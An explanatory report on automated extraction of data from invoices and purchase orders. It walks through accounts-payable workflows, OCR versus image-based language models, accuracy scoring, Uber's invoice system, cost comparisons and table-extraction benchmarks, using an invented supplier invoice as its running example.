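# Automated data extraction from invoices and purchase orders: errors, costs and safeguards

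## How an invoice becomes a payment and how machines read it

Automated data extraction uses software to turn invoices and purchase orders into entries in a company's records. An invoice is a supplier's request for payment. A purchase order is the buyer's list of what it is ordering, with quantities and prices. Some suppliers already send invoices as data, but most documents still arrive as pages designed for a human reader, and every supplier uses a different layout. The systems that pay bills and ship goods need the same content as separate, labelled values. Clerks used to type those values in, but software now does much of this work. In recent years, that software has often included a large language model, the kind of system behind chat assistants.

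Take an invoice from an invented supplier, Lindner Office Supply, for desk lamps and cable trays:

```
LINDNER OFFICE SUPPLY GMBH, VIENNA        INVOICE 2026-0417
VAT no. ATU12345678                       Date        03/11/2026

Due         03/12/2026

Your order  70381

Description           Qty     Unit price        Amount
Desk lamp              12          40.00        480.00
Cable tray              5          20.00        100.00

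                               Net              580.00
                               VAT 20%          116.00
                               Total EUR        696.00

Please pay to IBAN AT61 1904 3002 3457 3201
```

VAT is value added tax, and the IBAN is the supplier's international bank account number. Values that appear once per document, such as the invoice number, the date or the total, are called header fields, even when they are at the bottom of the page. Each row of the table is called a line item.

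### From arrival to payment

*Streamlining the Payment Process While Maintaining Effective Internal Control* (2000), a guide from GAO, the US federal government's audit office, divides a purchase into five steps: an official authorises the order, staff receive and accept the goods, the invoice arrives, officials approve and authorise payment, and the buyer pays. When the invoice arrives, the buyer should already have its own records of what it ordered and what the warehouse received, so it can check the supplier's figures against both.

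Accounts payable is the department and process that records and pays what a company owes its suppliers. An invoice there goes through capture, extraction, matching, approval, posting and payment. Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview (preview)* describes how a product for its accounting system, Business Central, handles the early stages. For capture, the software monitors a mailbox and creates an entry for every PDF attached to an incoming email. For extraction, it sends the PDF to a service that performs optical character recognition (OCR), which turns an image of text into characters.

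The software then looks for Lindner in the supplier master file, the company's own list of approved suppliers with their tax numbers and bank details. According to Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent*, it tries exact registration numbers first, then similar names and addresses, then an AI search through past transactions. If it finds no match, a person can tell it to create a new supplier record, but the record stays blocked until someone clears it because, Microsoft explains, companies usually telephone a new supplier's finance department before they trust its bank account. Once the software has a supplier, it suggests a ledger account for each line and prepares a draft, which a person reviews and approves. Microsoft lists matching against purchase orders among the functions it has yet to add.

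A three-way match compares an invoice with the purchase order and the record of goods received before the buyer pays. GAO lists what clerks traditionally compared: the identity of the goods, the quantities ordered, received and billed, the condition of what arrived, and the unit price. If necessary, they adjusted the invoice to what the agency had accepted. Suppose the warehouse counted 12 lamps but only 4 trays. The buyer then owes 480.00 + 80.00 = 560.00 net, plus 112.00 in VAT, for a total of 672.00. *Prompt Payment Act* (2024), a chapter of the US Defense Department's financial regulations, requires the department's offices in most cases to match the contract, the receipt and acceptance report and a proper invoice before paying. Delivery alone does not ordinarily justify payment, because an official also has to accept the goods.

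O'Reilly's *Accounts Payable Best Practices*, a chapter of an accounting handbook, says that the three documents "almost never match". If software misreads a quantity, the match will usually fail and someone will review it. But that reviewer also routinely sees genuine mismatches, and has to work out whether the supplier, the warehouse or the software is at fault. The match also covers only the details the documents share, so an invoice with a correct total but a wrong bank account number passes. Buyers therefore also need to check the account number against the supplier master file.

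The next step is approval. In GAO's description, the unit that ordered the goods confirms that they arrived and met the specification, while separate designated officials authorise payment and can be personally liable for it. Posting records the invoice in the accounts, in this example as 580.00 of purchases, 116.00 of VAT and a debt of 696.00 to Lindner. The bank transfer then settles the debt.

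### The same order, read by the seller

Before any of this, order 70381 reached Lindner by email, and a clerk or a program had to turn it into a sales order. Microsoft also has software for this step, the Sales Order Agent. According to Microsoft, it identifies the customer by the sender's email address, searches the item list for the products named in the message, checks stock and drafts a quote with quantities, units and prices. A person at the seller reviews the quote before it goes out. When the customer confirms, the software converts the quote into an order, and a person reviews that message too. Dynamics Communities' *Introduction to the Sales Order Agent in Business Central* adds that the software also takes PDF and image attachments, and that a company can set it to convert quotes into orders automatically.

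An error at this point affects what is shipped. If the software reads 5 trays as 15, the warehouse packs 15. The delivery note and invoice both follow the sales order, so Lindner's own documents all match. The mistake comes to light when the buyer compares the 5 trays ordered with the 15 received and billed. By then one party has paid for freight, and one of them must pay to send ten trays back. A wrong product code does more harm, since the buyer also goes without what it needed. When the order is entered, the seller has no receiving report to check it against. Its best protection is to send the order back for confirmation, which works only if the customer reads it.

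### The record a system returns

An extraction system fills in a schema, the list of fields it must return, with the type and meaning of each. For the Lindner invoice the finished record might look like this in JSON, a plain-text format for labelled values:

```
{
  "supplier_name": "Lindner Office Supply GmbH",
  "supplier_vat_number": "ATU12345678",
  "iban": "AT611904300234573201",
  "invoice_number": "2026-0417",
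  "invoice_date": "2026-11-03",
  "due_date": "2026-12-03",
  "purchase_order": "70381",
  "currency": "EUR",
  "net_total": 580.00,
  "vat_rate": 20,
  "vat_amount": 116.00,
  "total": 696.00,
  "line_items": [
    {"description": "Desk lamp", "quantity": 12,
     "unit_price": 40.00, "amount": 480.00},
    {"description": "Cable tray", "quantity": 5,
     "unit_price": 20.00, "amount": 100.00}
  ]
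}
```

That makes twenty values: twelve header fields, and two line items with four values each.

A good schema removes ambiguities that a clerk would settle without noticing. The date 03/11/2026 means 3 November in Vienna and 11 March in Chicago, so the schema requires the year, month and day in a fixed order. A unit price also needs a definition. Microsoft's invoice schema for its document-reading service defines it as the net or gross price of one unit, depending on a setting. In *Information Extraction from Electricity Invoices with General-Purpose Large Language Models*, Gómez and Sánchez (2026) had to distinguish the customer's name on the covering letter from the name in the contract, because the two can differ within one document.

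Constrained decoding, described in *Invoice Information Extraction* (Yashwant, Paikray and colleagues, 2025), lets a model produce only text that fits the schema. This guarantees that the total field contains a number, but the number may not be the correct total of 696.00.

### Two ways of reading the page

Early systems relied on templates. Someone marked where the total appeared on each supplier's layout, and the software extracted whatever characters were there, so each new layout needed a new template. Machine learning at first only partly reduced this dependence on known layouts. Gómez and Sánchez cite an earlier method for Spanish electricity invoices whose precision, the share of returned values that are right, was 91.86% on layouts from its training data and 67.20% on new ones. LayoutLM, a 2020 model, used each word's position on the page as well as the word itself. Wang, Zhan and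 colleagues (2026) point out in *From Recognition to Reasoning* that it still depended on a separate OCR program, whereas Donut, from 2022, produced text directly from the page image. Companies still choose between these approaches, though now mostly with general-purpose models.

On the OCR route, one program recognises the characters and a language model then labels them. Fehlis, Bengfort and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Document AI*, describe such a system, built for scanned forms and running at thousands of multipage documents an hour. It begins by sorting pages by type, since the type determines which schema applies. A cheap program compares each page image with stored examples, and only the doubtful 4% of pages go to a more expensive model. (The 96% accuracy that Fehlis and colleagues report belongs to this sorting step, not to the extracted values.)

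OCR comes next. One neural network finds where the words are, and another recognises the characters in each. The output is a list of words, each with a confidence score and the coordinates of a box around it. For the Lindner invoice, the list would include "12", "40.00" and "480.00", in boxes at the same height on the page. The system then joins the pages into one text and passes it to a language model together with the schema. The model has to identify 696.00 as the total and 580.00 as the net amount.

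The difficulty of labelling an invoice depends heavily on how software converts the page into a line of text. Read row by row, the table gives "Desk lamp 12 40.00 480.00", which is easy to label. Read column by column, it gives "Desk lamp Cable tray 12 5 40.00 20.00 480.00 100.00", and the model must infer which values belong to the same row. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (2026) analyses the same difficulty in Office files, where a program has to select what to read and then put two-dimensional content in some order, and programs differ in how they do both. Conversion can also lose text. The tool that Gómez and Sánchez used could not extract words in page margins or inside images, where the supplier's name appears on many invoices.

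The other route is to give the page image to a multimodal model, a language model that takes images as well as text. As Yashwant and colleagues describe it, a vision encoder, the part of the model that processes images, turns the pixels into numerical features. The language model receives these features together with the instructions and the schema, then generates the record piece by piece. Because the page isn't first converted to text, the model can still use columns, ruled lines and type sizes to work out what belongs together.

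Direct comparisons generally favour giving the model an image of the document rather than converted text. Berghaus, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Modal Vision vs. Text-Based Parsing*, gave eight models the same documents as images and as text from Docling, an open-source conversion program. On scanned invoices, the best model got 92.71% of fields right from the image, while the best result from the text was 64.03%. On clean synthetic invoices, nearly every model scored 84% to 85% from the text, which suggests that the conversion had lost information no model could recover. The smallest model did better from the text, scoring 84.59% compared with 45.69% from the image.

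Docling's output may have been the weak point. *OCR or Not?* (Shen, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a study at the software company SAP, ran a similar comparison on real supply-chain and finance documents, using an OCR engine that SAP had built for the purpose. It measured F1, which combines precision with recall, the share of expected values that the system returned correctly. Gemini 1.5 Pro had the best average both times, with 76.8% from images and 74.1% from text. Images led to more misread characters but fewer values under the wrong label. The models in both studies have since had several successors, so the scores are out of date. The dependence of text results on the OCR engine, and of image results on the model's vision, is more likely to last.

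The choice also depends on factors other than accuracy. Fehlis and colleagues kept OCR because it cost less per page and preserved word-level evidence. When each word has a box marking its position, the system can store a source location (the page and area) for every value, and a program can check that "696.00" occurs among the recognised words. A model that works from the image alone doesn't provide a list of words to check against.

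Long codes are hard to read by either route. Berghaus and colleagues found that the IBAN was by far the worst-read field on their clean invoices, with zeros misread as the letters O or U. Unlike most other invoice fields, an IBAN contains two check digits, so a program can catch most of these errors by arithmetic.

### Scoring a reading

Suppose a system returns 18 values for the Lindner invoice, and 17 of them are right. The wrong one is the IBAN, which has a letter O in it. The system also leaves out the due date and the order number.

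- Precision = 17 / 18 = 94.4%
- Recall = 17 / 20 = 85.0%
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 89.5%

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower one when they are far apart. Suppose instead that the system drops the cable-tray line and gets everything else right. It returns 16 values, all correct. Precision is 100%, recall is 80% and F1 is 88.9%, almost the same score as before, though the failure is very different. A buyer who looked only at precision would not know that 100.00 of goods was missing.

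Scores also depend on what counts as a correct answer, so two published percentages are comparable only if the scoring rules are. Berghaus and colleagues ignored differences in date format and spacing but counted differences in commas and dots as errors, because 1.200 can mean 1,200 in one country and 1.2 in another. Wang and colleagues used a language model to judge names, so that "Co." could be accepted for "Company", and did not penalise a blank where the page has no value.

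All these measures count individual fields, but a company pays whole invoices. In the first example, 85% of the fields were right, but the invoice as a whole was wrong. If an invoice has 20 fields, each with a 99% chance of being right, and errors in different fields are independent, the chance that the whole invoice is right is 0.99^20, or about 82%. A company with 10,000 invoices a month would then have about 1,800 with at least one error. At 99.9% accuracy per field, the share of fully correct invoices rises to 98%.

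Independence is a rough assumption because errors cluster. Gómez and Sánchez found that layout was the main thing that made an invoice easy or hard to read, so a supplier with an awkward layout will cause errors month after month, and a crooked scan can spoil many fields at once. A thousand invoices with 20 fields each hold 20,000 values, and at 99% accuracy 200 of those are wrong. The number of clean invoices then ranges from 800, if every error falls on a different invoice, to 990, if all the errors fall on just ten. The figure of 818, which assumes independence, is therefore close to the worst case, and most buyers should do somewhat better. Long documents are still a problem, though. Gómez and Sánchez's best F1 was 97.61%, on layouts with at least 51 fields each. If that were the accuracy per field and errors were independent, at most 29% of the invoices would be free of mistakes.

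To help identify the 18% of documents that contain an error, systems give each value a confidence score, an estimate of how likely the value is to be right. Microsoft's *Custom models* explains that a score of 0.95 means the value is probably correct 19 times out of 20, and that companies can use the score to decide whether to accept a value automatically or send it to a person. If an invoice has 20 values that each score exactly 0.95, every field meets a threshold of 0.95, but the chance that the whole invoice is right is 36%, assuming the scores are accurate and the errors independent.

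Thresholds of this kind make straight-through processing possible, in which a document goes from receipt to posting or payment without anyone looking at it. Yashwant and colleagues recommend tracking both the share of documents that go straight through and the rate of false auto-approvals, which are documents the software passed but should have stopped. Loosening the threshold raises both. Paying invoices without examining each one predates language models. In the 1960s, US agencies began examining only random samples of their smaller invoices. Under GAO's test, sampling is worthwhile only if the cost of examining the sample, plus the projected losses from undetected errors, is less than the cost of examining every invoice.

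## Uber's invoice system: a company deployment in detail

In April 2025 Uber published a post, *Advancing Invoice Document Processing at Uber using GenAI*, describing how it extracts data from its suppliers' invoices. The invoices come from thousands of suppliers, in more than 25 languages. The system has to capture 15 to 20 attributes from each invoice, plus its line items, and some invoices are scans, contain handwriting or run to several pages. Uber's engineers wrote the post to present a success, but it gives enough detail to follow an invoice through the system and work out roughly what the published figures mean.

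### From the supplier's email to the ledger

An Uber employee raises a purchase order with an approved supplier, who must send a PDF invoice against that order. Suppliers can submit the PDF through Uber's supplier website or by email, and software opens a ticket for each emailed invoice. Emailed invoices used to go to a clerk or to a bot, a script that imitates a clerk's typing and clicking, and a person briefly checked the result. The bots needed hand-written rules for each new format, and Uber found that the bots could not keep up as the number of formats grew.

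The new system accepts PDFs that someone uploads or that an ingestion service collects from open tickets. The PDFs go to TextSense, a platform Uber built to read all kinds of documents. TextSense stores the file, converts it to a standard format and enhances poor scans. Uber's computer-vision service performs OCR, and a language model then extracts the invoice number, date, amounts and line items.

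For emailed invoices, TextSense also reads the message, which may contain details that the PDF lacks. Using the email can also cause errors. Northeastern University's *Inside the Noise* (2026), a post about invoices in real-estate management, describes a file that holds two invoices and an email explaining where the work on one of them took place. Software that applies the email to both invoices will charge the other one to the wrong property.

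Business rules then check the values against databases and add information the company needs that isn't on the page. A person reviews every invoice, with the record, the PDF, and any alerts and warnings on one screen, so the work involves more reading than typing or clicking. Once the reviewer approves the invoice, it goes to the accounting system for approval and payment. Uber depends on the reviewer to catch the software's errors.

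### Flan-T5 against GPT-4

To choose a model, Uber took a year of its own invoices. The text of each PDF was the input, and the values Uber had on record for that invoice were the correct answers. Uber used 90% of this data to fine-tune (further train) several open models, including Meta's Llama 2 and Google's Flan-T5, and kept 10% for testing. It compared these models with OpenAI's GPT-4, which it did not fine-tune.

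Flan-T5 exceeded 90% accuracy on header fields and did well on the first line item. From the second line onwards, it was considerably less accurate and invented data. On the Lindner invoice, a model with this fault might return the desk lamps correctly and then replace the cable trays with something Lindner never sold. GPT-4 was slightly worse on header fields but better on line items, and Uber chose it after weighing costs and benefits.

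Uber doesn't explain why the second line was so much harder than the first. Many invoices may have only one line, which would leave few examples of later lines. The answers Uber trained on may also have contributed.

### What past entries teach a model

A ledger records what a company decided about an invoice, which can differ from what is printed on the invoice. *More Than Meets the Eye* (2026), an earlier Northeastern University post favorable to the invoice start-up PredictAP, separates fields that software can read from fields it has to predict. A supplier prints its name and the date, but not the buyer's internal supplier code or ledger account, which it doesn't know. Some fields can be either, because a company may keep the supplier's invoice number or assign its own, and may replace the printed due date with one based on the contract.

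Suppose Lindner's contract with a buyer allows 45 days for payment. The invoice of 3 November shows 3 December as the due date, but the buyer's clerks always follow the contract and enter 18 December. A model trained on their entries will learn to return a date that appears nowhere on the page. This is useful until the contract changes, but then the model will keep adding 45 days, and nobody can open it and correct the rule. The model will also learn any mistake that the clerks make consistently.

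Testing on the same ledger hides the problem, because a model that copies the invoice faithfully is marked wrong wherever the clerk entered something different, whether or not the clerk was right. Flan-T5's small lead on header fields may therefore have come partly from imitating Uber's clerks.

Uber reports that fine-tuned models learned the company's business rules but also produced made-up data, while GPT-4 handled Uber's own patterns poorly but was good at finding what was in the document. Uber therefore used GPT-4 only to read the page and put the rules into a separate layer of software. Someone has to write and maintain those rules, but a company can inspect them and change them on the day a contract changes.

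Patel, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), at the insurer John Hancock, describe an extreme case of a learned habit in *Beyond Accuracy*. They fine-tuned small models on synthetic bank checks, all dated 2024, then gave one of the models 400 checks of an unfamiliar design. The model returned the same date, 06/05/2024, for every check. That error is easy to notice, but a habit that is right for nine suppliers out of ten would be much harder to spot.

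Line items add a further difficulty because clerks can record them differently from how the invoice lists them. Northeastern University gives the example of a bill for tea, milk and cookies at $10 each, which a clerk recorded as $10 from one account and $20 from another. The ledger doesn't show which items were grouped together, or why. If Uber's clerks also merged or split lines, Flan-T5 would have learned from the training data that the lines in its answer need not match the lines on the page. That would be consistent with the lines it invented, though Uber doesn't say whether its clerks did this.

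### Choosing the ledger code

Assigning an invoice to a ledger account is called coding, and it can go wrong even when every value on the invoice is right. In *Where A Small Language Model Helps in Invoice Categorisation*, Ceccherini, Lawson and Salhan (2026) studied 2,168 real invoices that professional accountants had sorted into 12 categories. The invoices came from seven clients of a British accountancy firm. A simple rule that gave each invoice its supplier's most frequent past code worked fairly well, because businesses tend to buy the same things from the same suppliers. A fine-tuned model with about 22 million parameters, tiny by current standards, did better, with 96% accuracy.

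The hardest category was the director's loan account, which records money passing between a company and its director. A supermarket receipt can belong there or under ordinary purchases, depending on who paid and whether the goods were for the business, neither of which the receipt shows. When Ceccherini and colleagues also gave the model the client's type of business, such as a fish and chip restaurant, its best F1 on this category rose from 0.53 to 0.71, still far below its overall accuracy.

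In the first test, the training and test data included invoices from the same clients. When the researchers held out a whole client, the supplier rule performed very badly, because a new client has new suppliers. The small model needed about 100 of that client's invoices to reach an F1 of 0.9. Uber's test may have had a similar overlap. If Uber made its 90/10 split at random, most suppliers in the test data were also in the training data, so the test gives little evidence of how well the system handles new suppliers.

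Coding is also hard to score. Suppose an invoice charges $10 to property P1 from account A1 and $20 to property P2 from account A2, and the software swaps the two properties. Both lines are then wrong, as Northeastern University points out, but a count of individual codes could still give the software full marks because every code it returned belongs somewhere on the invoice.

### Renting a model or running one

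Uber chose a commercial model in 2025, when the open models it had tried could not handle line items. Small open models can now do very well on narrower tasks. Patel and colleagues tested models on 750 synthetic checks with four fields each. Their best fine-tuned open model had an F1 of 0.985, against 0.928 for GPT-5, the best commercial system. The open model got all four fields right on 88.9% of checks, while no commercial system did so on more than 45.4%. Dates explain much of the gap, because several commercial models returned every date-like string on the check.

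The open models had an advantage in this comparison because they had trained on 2,998 checks from the same generator, while the commercial models had no examples. Since the test, OpenAI and Anthropic have also replaced those commercial models several times. But *When Agents Fail to Act* (2026) reports a similar result for invoice reconciliation, where the best open models of around 32 billion parameters matched closed ones.

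Cost depends mainly on volume. Patel and colleagues estimate that a self-hosted model costs $15,000 to set up and $734 a month for a rented graphics processor, with almost no cost per document. OCR followed by GPT-4.1 costs $8,000 to set up and $0.003 per document. Over a year, the two cost the same at a monthly volume V where

15,000 + 12 × 734 = 8,000 + 12 × 0.003 × V

This gives a break-even volume V of about 439,000 documents a month, below which the commercial service is cheaper. Adding $1,000 a month for upkeep of the self-hosted system raises the break-even volume to about 770,000. Uber doesn't publish its invoice volume, so an outsider cannot tell whether it is above or below break-even.

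Governance rules can determine which system a company chooses before it considers cost. In one worked example, Patel and colleagues assume that documents may not leave the company's own systems, which rules out every commercial service. They also require an answer within five seconds on a modest processor, which rules out their two most accurate models. The remaining model has an F1 of 0.906, which fell to 0.788 on the unfamiliar checks. A company that chose on test accuracy alone could have ended up with the model that gave every check the same date, whose F1 fell further, from 0.983 to 0.593.

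### What Uber's results measure

Uber reports 90% overall accuracy, with 35% of invoices reaching 99.5% and 65% exceeding 80%. The average time to handle an invoice fell by 70%, manual invoicing halved, and costs were 25% to 30% lower than with the manual process.

The accuracy figures allow two readings. If the 65% includes the 35%, then another 35% of invoices scored 80% or less, which on an invoice with 20 values means at least four errors. If the 65% means all the remaining invoices, they must average about 85% for the total to reach 90%, or three errors each. On either reading, reviewers had a lot to correct. Even the best group was not free of errors: 99.5% is one wrong value in 200, or about one invoice in ten with a mistake. (These sums assume that Uber averaged over invoices and gave every field equal weight.)

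Uber scores each field by a suitable kind of match, so an invoice number must be exactly right, while a description can be close. This is sensible, but averaging the scores across fields gives a wrong amount the same weight as a wrong description, even though only the wrong amount changes what the company pays.

Handling time fell by 70%, but costs fell by less than half as much. Perhaps the faster handling applied to only half the invoices, since manual invoicing halved. That would cut labour by about 35%, and the cost of the software would offset part of the saving. Uber gives no breakdown, so this is a guess.

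More importantly, Uber doesn't report how many errors reviewers missed, how many reached payment, or how much money went to the wrong supplier or in the wrong amount. It also doesn't give an error rate for the old process. The published results support the claim that invoices became cheaper and faster to process, but they don't show whether payments became more or less accurate.

### A perfect record and a new layout

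Uber next planned to remove human review in cases where past accuracy had been 100%. It had found that a small group of suppliers sends many of its invoices, so automating invoices from a few reliable suppliers could save a lot of work.

A perfect record on a few invoices doesn't rule out a high error rate. If a supplier's last 20 invoices were all extracted correctly, the true error rate could still be as high as 14% at the usual 95% confidence level. After 100 correct invoices, the limit is about 3%. Both limits assume that future invoices resemble past ones, so they don't hold if the layout changes.

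Suppose Lindner changes its accounting software, and its new invoices include any unpaid balance in the total at the bottom. Northeastern University describes how this leads to a double payment. A supplier issues invoices on 1 February and 1 March. The customer pays the first on 2 March, too late for the second to reflect it. If software reads the second invoice on 15 March and takes the bottom figure as the amount due, the customer pays for February twice. The software has read the figure correctly, and Lindner's record is still perfect. Matching the invoice against the purchase order should stop this payment, but it would not catch a misread due date.

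A general-purpose model should handle a redesigned invoice better than the older trained systems did. Gómez and Sánchez gave two such models examples from one family of layouts and tested them on another. Precision was 95.24% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 91.50% for Mistral-small, which is good for an unfamiliar layout, but a supplier with those scores would not have qualified for full automation. Mistral-small also tended to fill in fields that weren't on the page, a particular risk if the redesign removes a field.

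A safer rule would use the layout as well as the supplier's history. *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a check, built at the Singapore bank OCBC. The software lays a grid over the page, marks the squares that contain text and searches for earlier documents with a similar pattern. It then checks whether each value is where that field usually appears. It combines this with the legibility of the print, arithmetic checks and a second model's reading to estimate the probability that the value is right. If no earlier page looks similar, the layout check contributes little, and the value is more likely to go to a person.

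The results also show that full automation was far from safe on varied invoices. On a public set of real invoices, Jin and colleagues could accept 28% of fields automatically if they tolerated errors in 5% of the accepted values, and 49% if they tolerated 10%. Using the models' own confidence scores, they could accept less than 2% of fields even at the 10% limit. In *Beyond Logprobs*, Kumar (2026) had GPT-4o read invoices from the same collection twice, once field by field and once by listing whatever values it found, and treated disagreement as a warning. GPT-4o failed on about 26% of the fields. Of the values to which the combined system gave the highest confidence scores, 99.1% were right, though the test covered only 267 fields.

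Full automation would also make Uber's accuracy figures unreliable, a problem Uber doesn't discuss. The figures depend on people correcting the software, so once nobody reviews a supplier's invoices, that supplier's record stays at 100% however many mistakes the software makes. To get reliable figures, Uber would have to go on checking a random sample of those invoices. Jin and colleagues rely on checks of this kind, which banks already have to make, to keep their system up to date.

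### Deployments with error figures

*Beyond LLM Wrappers* (2026), which covers 15 deployments of financial AI, reports that early pilots produced wrong totals and made-up invoice numbers, discounts and suppliers. The remedy was to check the output against the company's own accounting records.

*MADP* (Gosmar and Zenezini, 2026) reports accuracy for whole documents, before and after human review. The system, from the Italian software company Tesisquare, had processed 955 documents in production by January 2026. Of these, 97% went through without falling back on older software or manual entry, but that figure doesn't measure whether the extracted values were right. The accuracy test used 100 documents, five from each of 20 categories of supplier and document type. A language model reading the PDF directly got 60% of documents entirely right. Sorting the documents, splitting files, converting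 pages to structured text and applying automatic checks raised this to 92.5%, and human review raised it to 98.5%.

So people corrected about four-fifths of the documents the software got wrong. At the same rate, a company with 100,000 invoices a year would still have 1,500 with an error after review. Reviewing a flagged document took about 45 seconds, compared with 120 seconds to process one by hand, a saving close to Uber's 70%. Gosmar and Zenezini also found more errors with new suppliers and advise companies to start with heavy review and reduce it gradually.

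Uber itself has published less since. Gartner's *How Uber Scaled Finance with AI in a High-Growth Environment* (2026), the announcement of a talk by Uber's head of finance technology, mentions "high levels of automation in critical areas" but gives no error rate. Uber Freight, Uber's logistics business, has gone further in removing people from the process. Its *From paper to payment* explains that a person used to review nearly every document before the company paid a carrier, but approval is now automatic unless the software finds a problem. Several language models read the proof of delivery, and the software compares it with Uber Freight's own record of the shipment, which provides an independent check that an invoice alone cannot.

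Uber Freight reports extraction accuracy above 99% and half as many billing disputes, but gives no figure for wrong payments. The number of disputes is a poor substitute because carriers usually complain when they are underpaid but have little reason to report an overpayment.

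## Values in the wrong row or column: tests by SAP and LlamaIndex

Uber's fine-tuned model did well on header fields but failed on line items after the first. Line items come from tables, where software can read every number correctly and still put some in the wrong row or column. Several published tests measure how often this happens, and many of the recent ones come from companies that sell extraction software. Two of the largest are by LlamaIndex employees and include the company's own product, LlamaExtract.

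### Rebuilding a table

*Benchmarking Table Extraction from Heterogeneous Scientific PDF Documents* (2025) divides table extraction into three tasks. Table detection finds the rectangle on the page that contains the table. Structure recognition finds the rows, columns and cells, including merged cells, which span several rows or columns. Content recognition reads the characters in each cell.

For structure recognition, the model in *ConRTF* (2026) looks for rows, columns, headers and section separators, which are full-width lines that introduce a group of rows. On the Lindner invoice, such a model should find one header row, two data rows and four columns. Each cell lies where a row and a column cross, and the software fills it with the words whose boxes fall inside it.

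The number 12 on that invoice means "twelve desk lamps" only because it is to the right of "Desk lamp" and below "Qty". If the software puts the line between two columns slightly too far left or right, 12 can end up in the wrong cell even though OCR read it correctly. Software can also lose information by dropping section separators. If an order lists three products under "Deliver to Vienna" and three under "Deliver to Graz", dropping those two separators leaves six correct rows with no indication of where to send the products.

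A multimodal model can skip these steps and write the rows directly from the image. This avoids errors in drawing the grid, but leaves no grid to inspect when a value is in the wrong place.

Irregular tables are common. Of the 1,820 tables that Pandey, Manchkanti and colleagues (2026) collected for *PulseBench-Tab* from documents such as financial filings and government reports, 48.1% had merged or spanning cells. Pandey works for Pulse AI, another extraction company. University researchers have also found that structure is harder to extract than content. In *FormStruct-Bench*, Ban, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested systems on forms laid out as tables and found them much better at reading what a form contains than at recovering how it is organised.

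### Forty lamps instead of twelve

Suppose software swaps the quantity and unit price columns on the Lindner invoice:

| Line | Quantity | Unit price | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desk lamp, as printed | 12 | 40.00 | 480.00 |
| Desk lamp, as extracted | 40 | 12.00 | 480.00 |
| Cable tray, as printed | 5 | 20.00 | 100.00 |
| Cable tray, as extracted | 20 | 5.00 | 100.00 |

The arithmetic in each row still works because 40 × 12 equals 12 × 40, and the net amount, VAT and total are correct. The buyer's three-way match should catch the error, since the buyer ordered and received 12 lamps and the extracted invoice shows 40. Even if nobody notices, the buyer pays Lindner the right amount.

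The same swap does far more damage when Lindner's software makes it on the purchase order. Lindner then ships 40 lamps and 20 trays and charges 580.00 for goods that normally cost 2,000.00. If the order states a total, checking it won't reveal the error, because it agrees with the extracted lines. Lindner's best chance of catching the error before shipping is to compare the extracted prices with its own price list, where a lamp costs 40.00. The decimal places are only a weak clue, because some documents also print quantities with decimals, such as "8.00 Pcs" in one document from SAP's study.

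Accuracy scores barely reflect this kind of damage. If the software swaps the two values in the lamp row only, 18 of the invoice's 20 values are still right, so it scores 90%. An extraction that misspells both product descriptions gets the same score, though only the swap could cause 28 extra lamps to be shipped.

In *ParseBench-2*, another LlamaIndex test, Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to make scores reflect the harm an error does. They classify swapped column headers as a critical error, which must lower the score of an otherwise perfect page by at least 10 points out of 100. A harmless difference, such as extra formatting code, must not lower the score. To check whether a scoring method follows these rules, they make one change at a time to a correct output and record how far the score falls.

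Doulcet and colleagues' new method for tables scored 87.8 on a scale where 100 means full compliance with their rules. The best earlier method they tried, from Pandey and colleagues, scored 58.2. LlamaIndex's own previous method scored −9.7, partly because it penalised 80% of the harmless changes. Doulcet and colleagues wrote the rules and then tuned the new method to follow them, so it had a large advantage in this comparison.

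Current systems do well on tables under the new scoring method. LlamaIndex's document reader LlamaParse scored 94.6, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 94.1 and Gemini 4 Argon scored 92.8. The pages included dense tables, financial statements and insurance rate tables, many of them harder than a typical invoice.

### Five difficult layouts

*ExtractBench* (Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 systems on 370 documents of 67 types, totalling 4,869 pages. It identifies five problematic table layouts, each with its own typical failure. All five can occur on invoices and purchase orders.

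A merged header such as "Quantity" may span two narrower columns, "Ordered" and "Shipped". If software confuses the two, the buyer could be billed for goods that are still in Lindner's warehouse.

Some tables put the labels down the left side and give each product its own column. Software that expects labels at the top can mistake each row for a product, so that one "line item" contains the quantities of every product.

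When a table crosses pages, the second page may repeat the headers, omit them or begin in the middle of a row, and software may miss the rest of the table altogether. Yashwant and colleagues rated Docling's support for multi-page invoices as limited. They attributed its incomplete line items to misread characters or inconsistent matching of boxes to fields. Researchers had little data on this problem until recently. *PubTables-v2* (2025) describes itself as the first dataset to contain multi-page tables.

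**Very long tables.** Software may stop before the end. The benchmark's longest list has 26,725 rows.

Software can fail to separate several values that share a cell. For example, a description cell might contain a product name, an article number and an order line. The software returns all three as one piece of text, even if the schema has a separate field for each.

The table below shows the average score, as a percentage, for each document layout. Codex is OpenAI's coding agent, a program that lets a model open files, write and run scripts, and check its own output. Agentic Plus is the most expensive version of LlamaExtract in this test.

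| Layout | Documents | LlamaExtract Agentic Plus | Codex with GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merged headers | 35 | 94.5 | 95.0 | 80.2 |
| Headers not above data | 42 | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.4 |
| Table crosses pages | 91 | 95.8 | 89.4 | 73.6 |
| More than 1,000 rows | 12 | 95.9 | 78.9 | 1.5 |
| Several values in one cell | 30 | 97.2 | 86.8 | 53.4 |

These scores cover whole documents, so they don't isolate the effect of the layout. For example, the 30 documents with several values in one cell average 39 pages, and their length probably explains much of Gemini's low score on them.

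### Neighbouring rows in SAP's documents

SAP's study shows these errors in supply-chain paperwork. Shen and colleagues used about 1,000 documents from two internal datasets, one from supply chains and one from finance, in English, Spanish, French and many other languages. Some of the tables had nested information or several values stacked in one cell. The researchers instructed each model to act as a warehouse manager reading a delivery note and to return header fields and line items, including item numbers, material numbers, quantities and units.

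The researchers tested each model with images, with OCR text, and with both together. Gemini 1.5 Pro achieved the best mean F1 in the study, 76.8, with images alone. Adding OCR text lowered its score slightly, to 75.6. The 76.8 averages 87.3 on the supply-chain documents and 66.4 on the finance documents, where Gemini 2.0 Pro did better with 73.3.

In one document the correct quantity was 3, but the model returned 12, which belonged to a neighbouring row. Both numbers were quantities from the same column, so a format check would not catch the error. Delivery notes often omit prices, and without them the quantity can't be checked by multiplying it by the unit price and comparing the result with the line total. If the warehouse accepts the figure, the receiving record used in the three-way match will show 12 items instead of 3.

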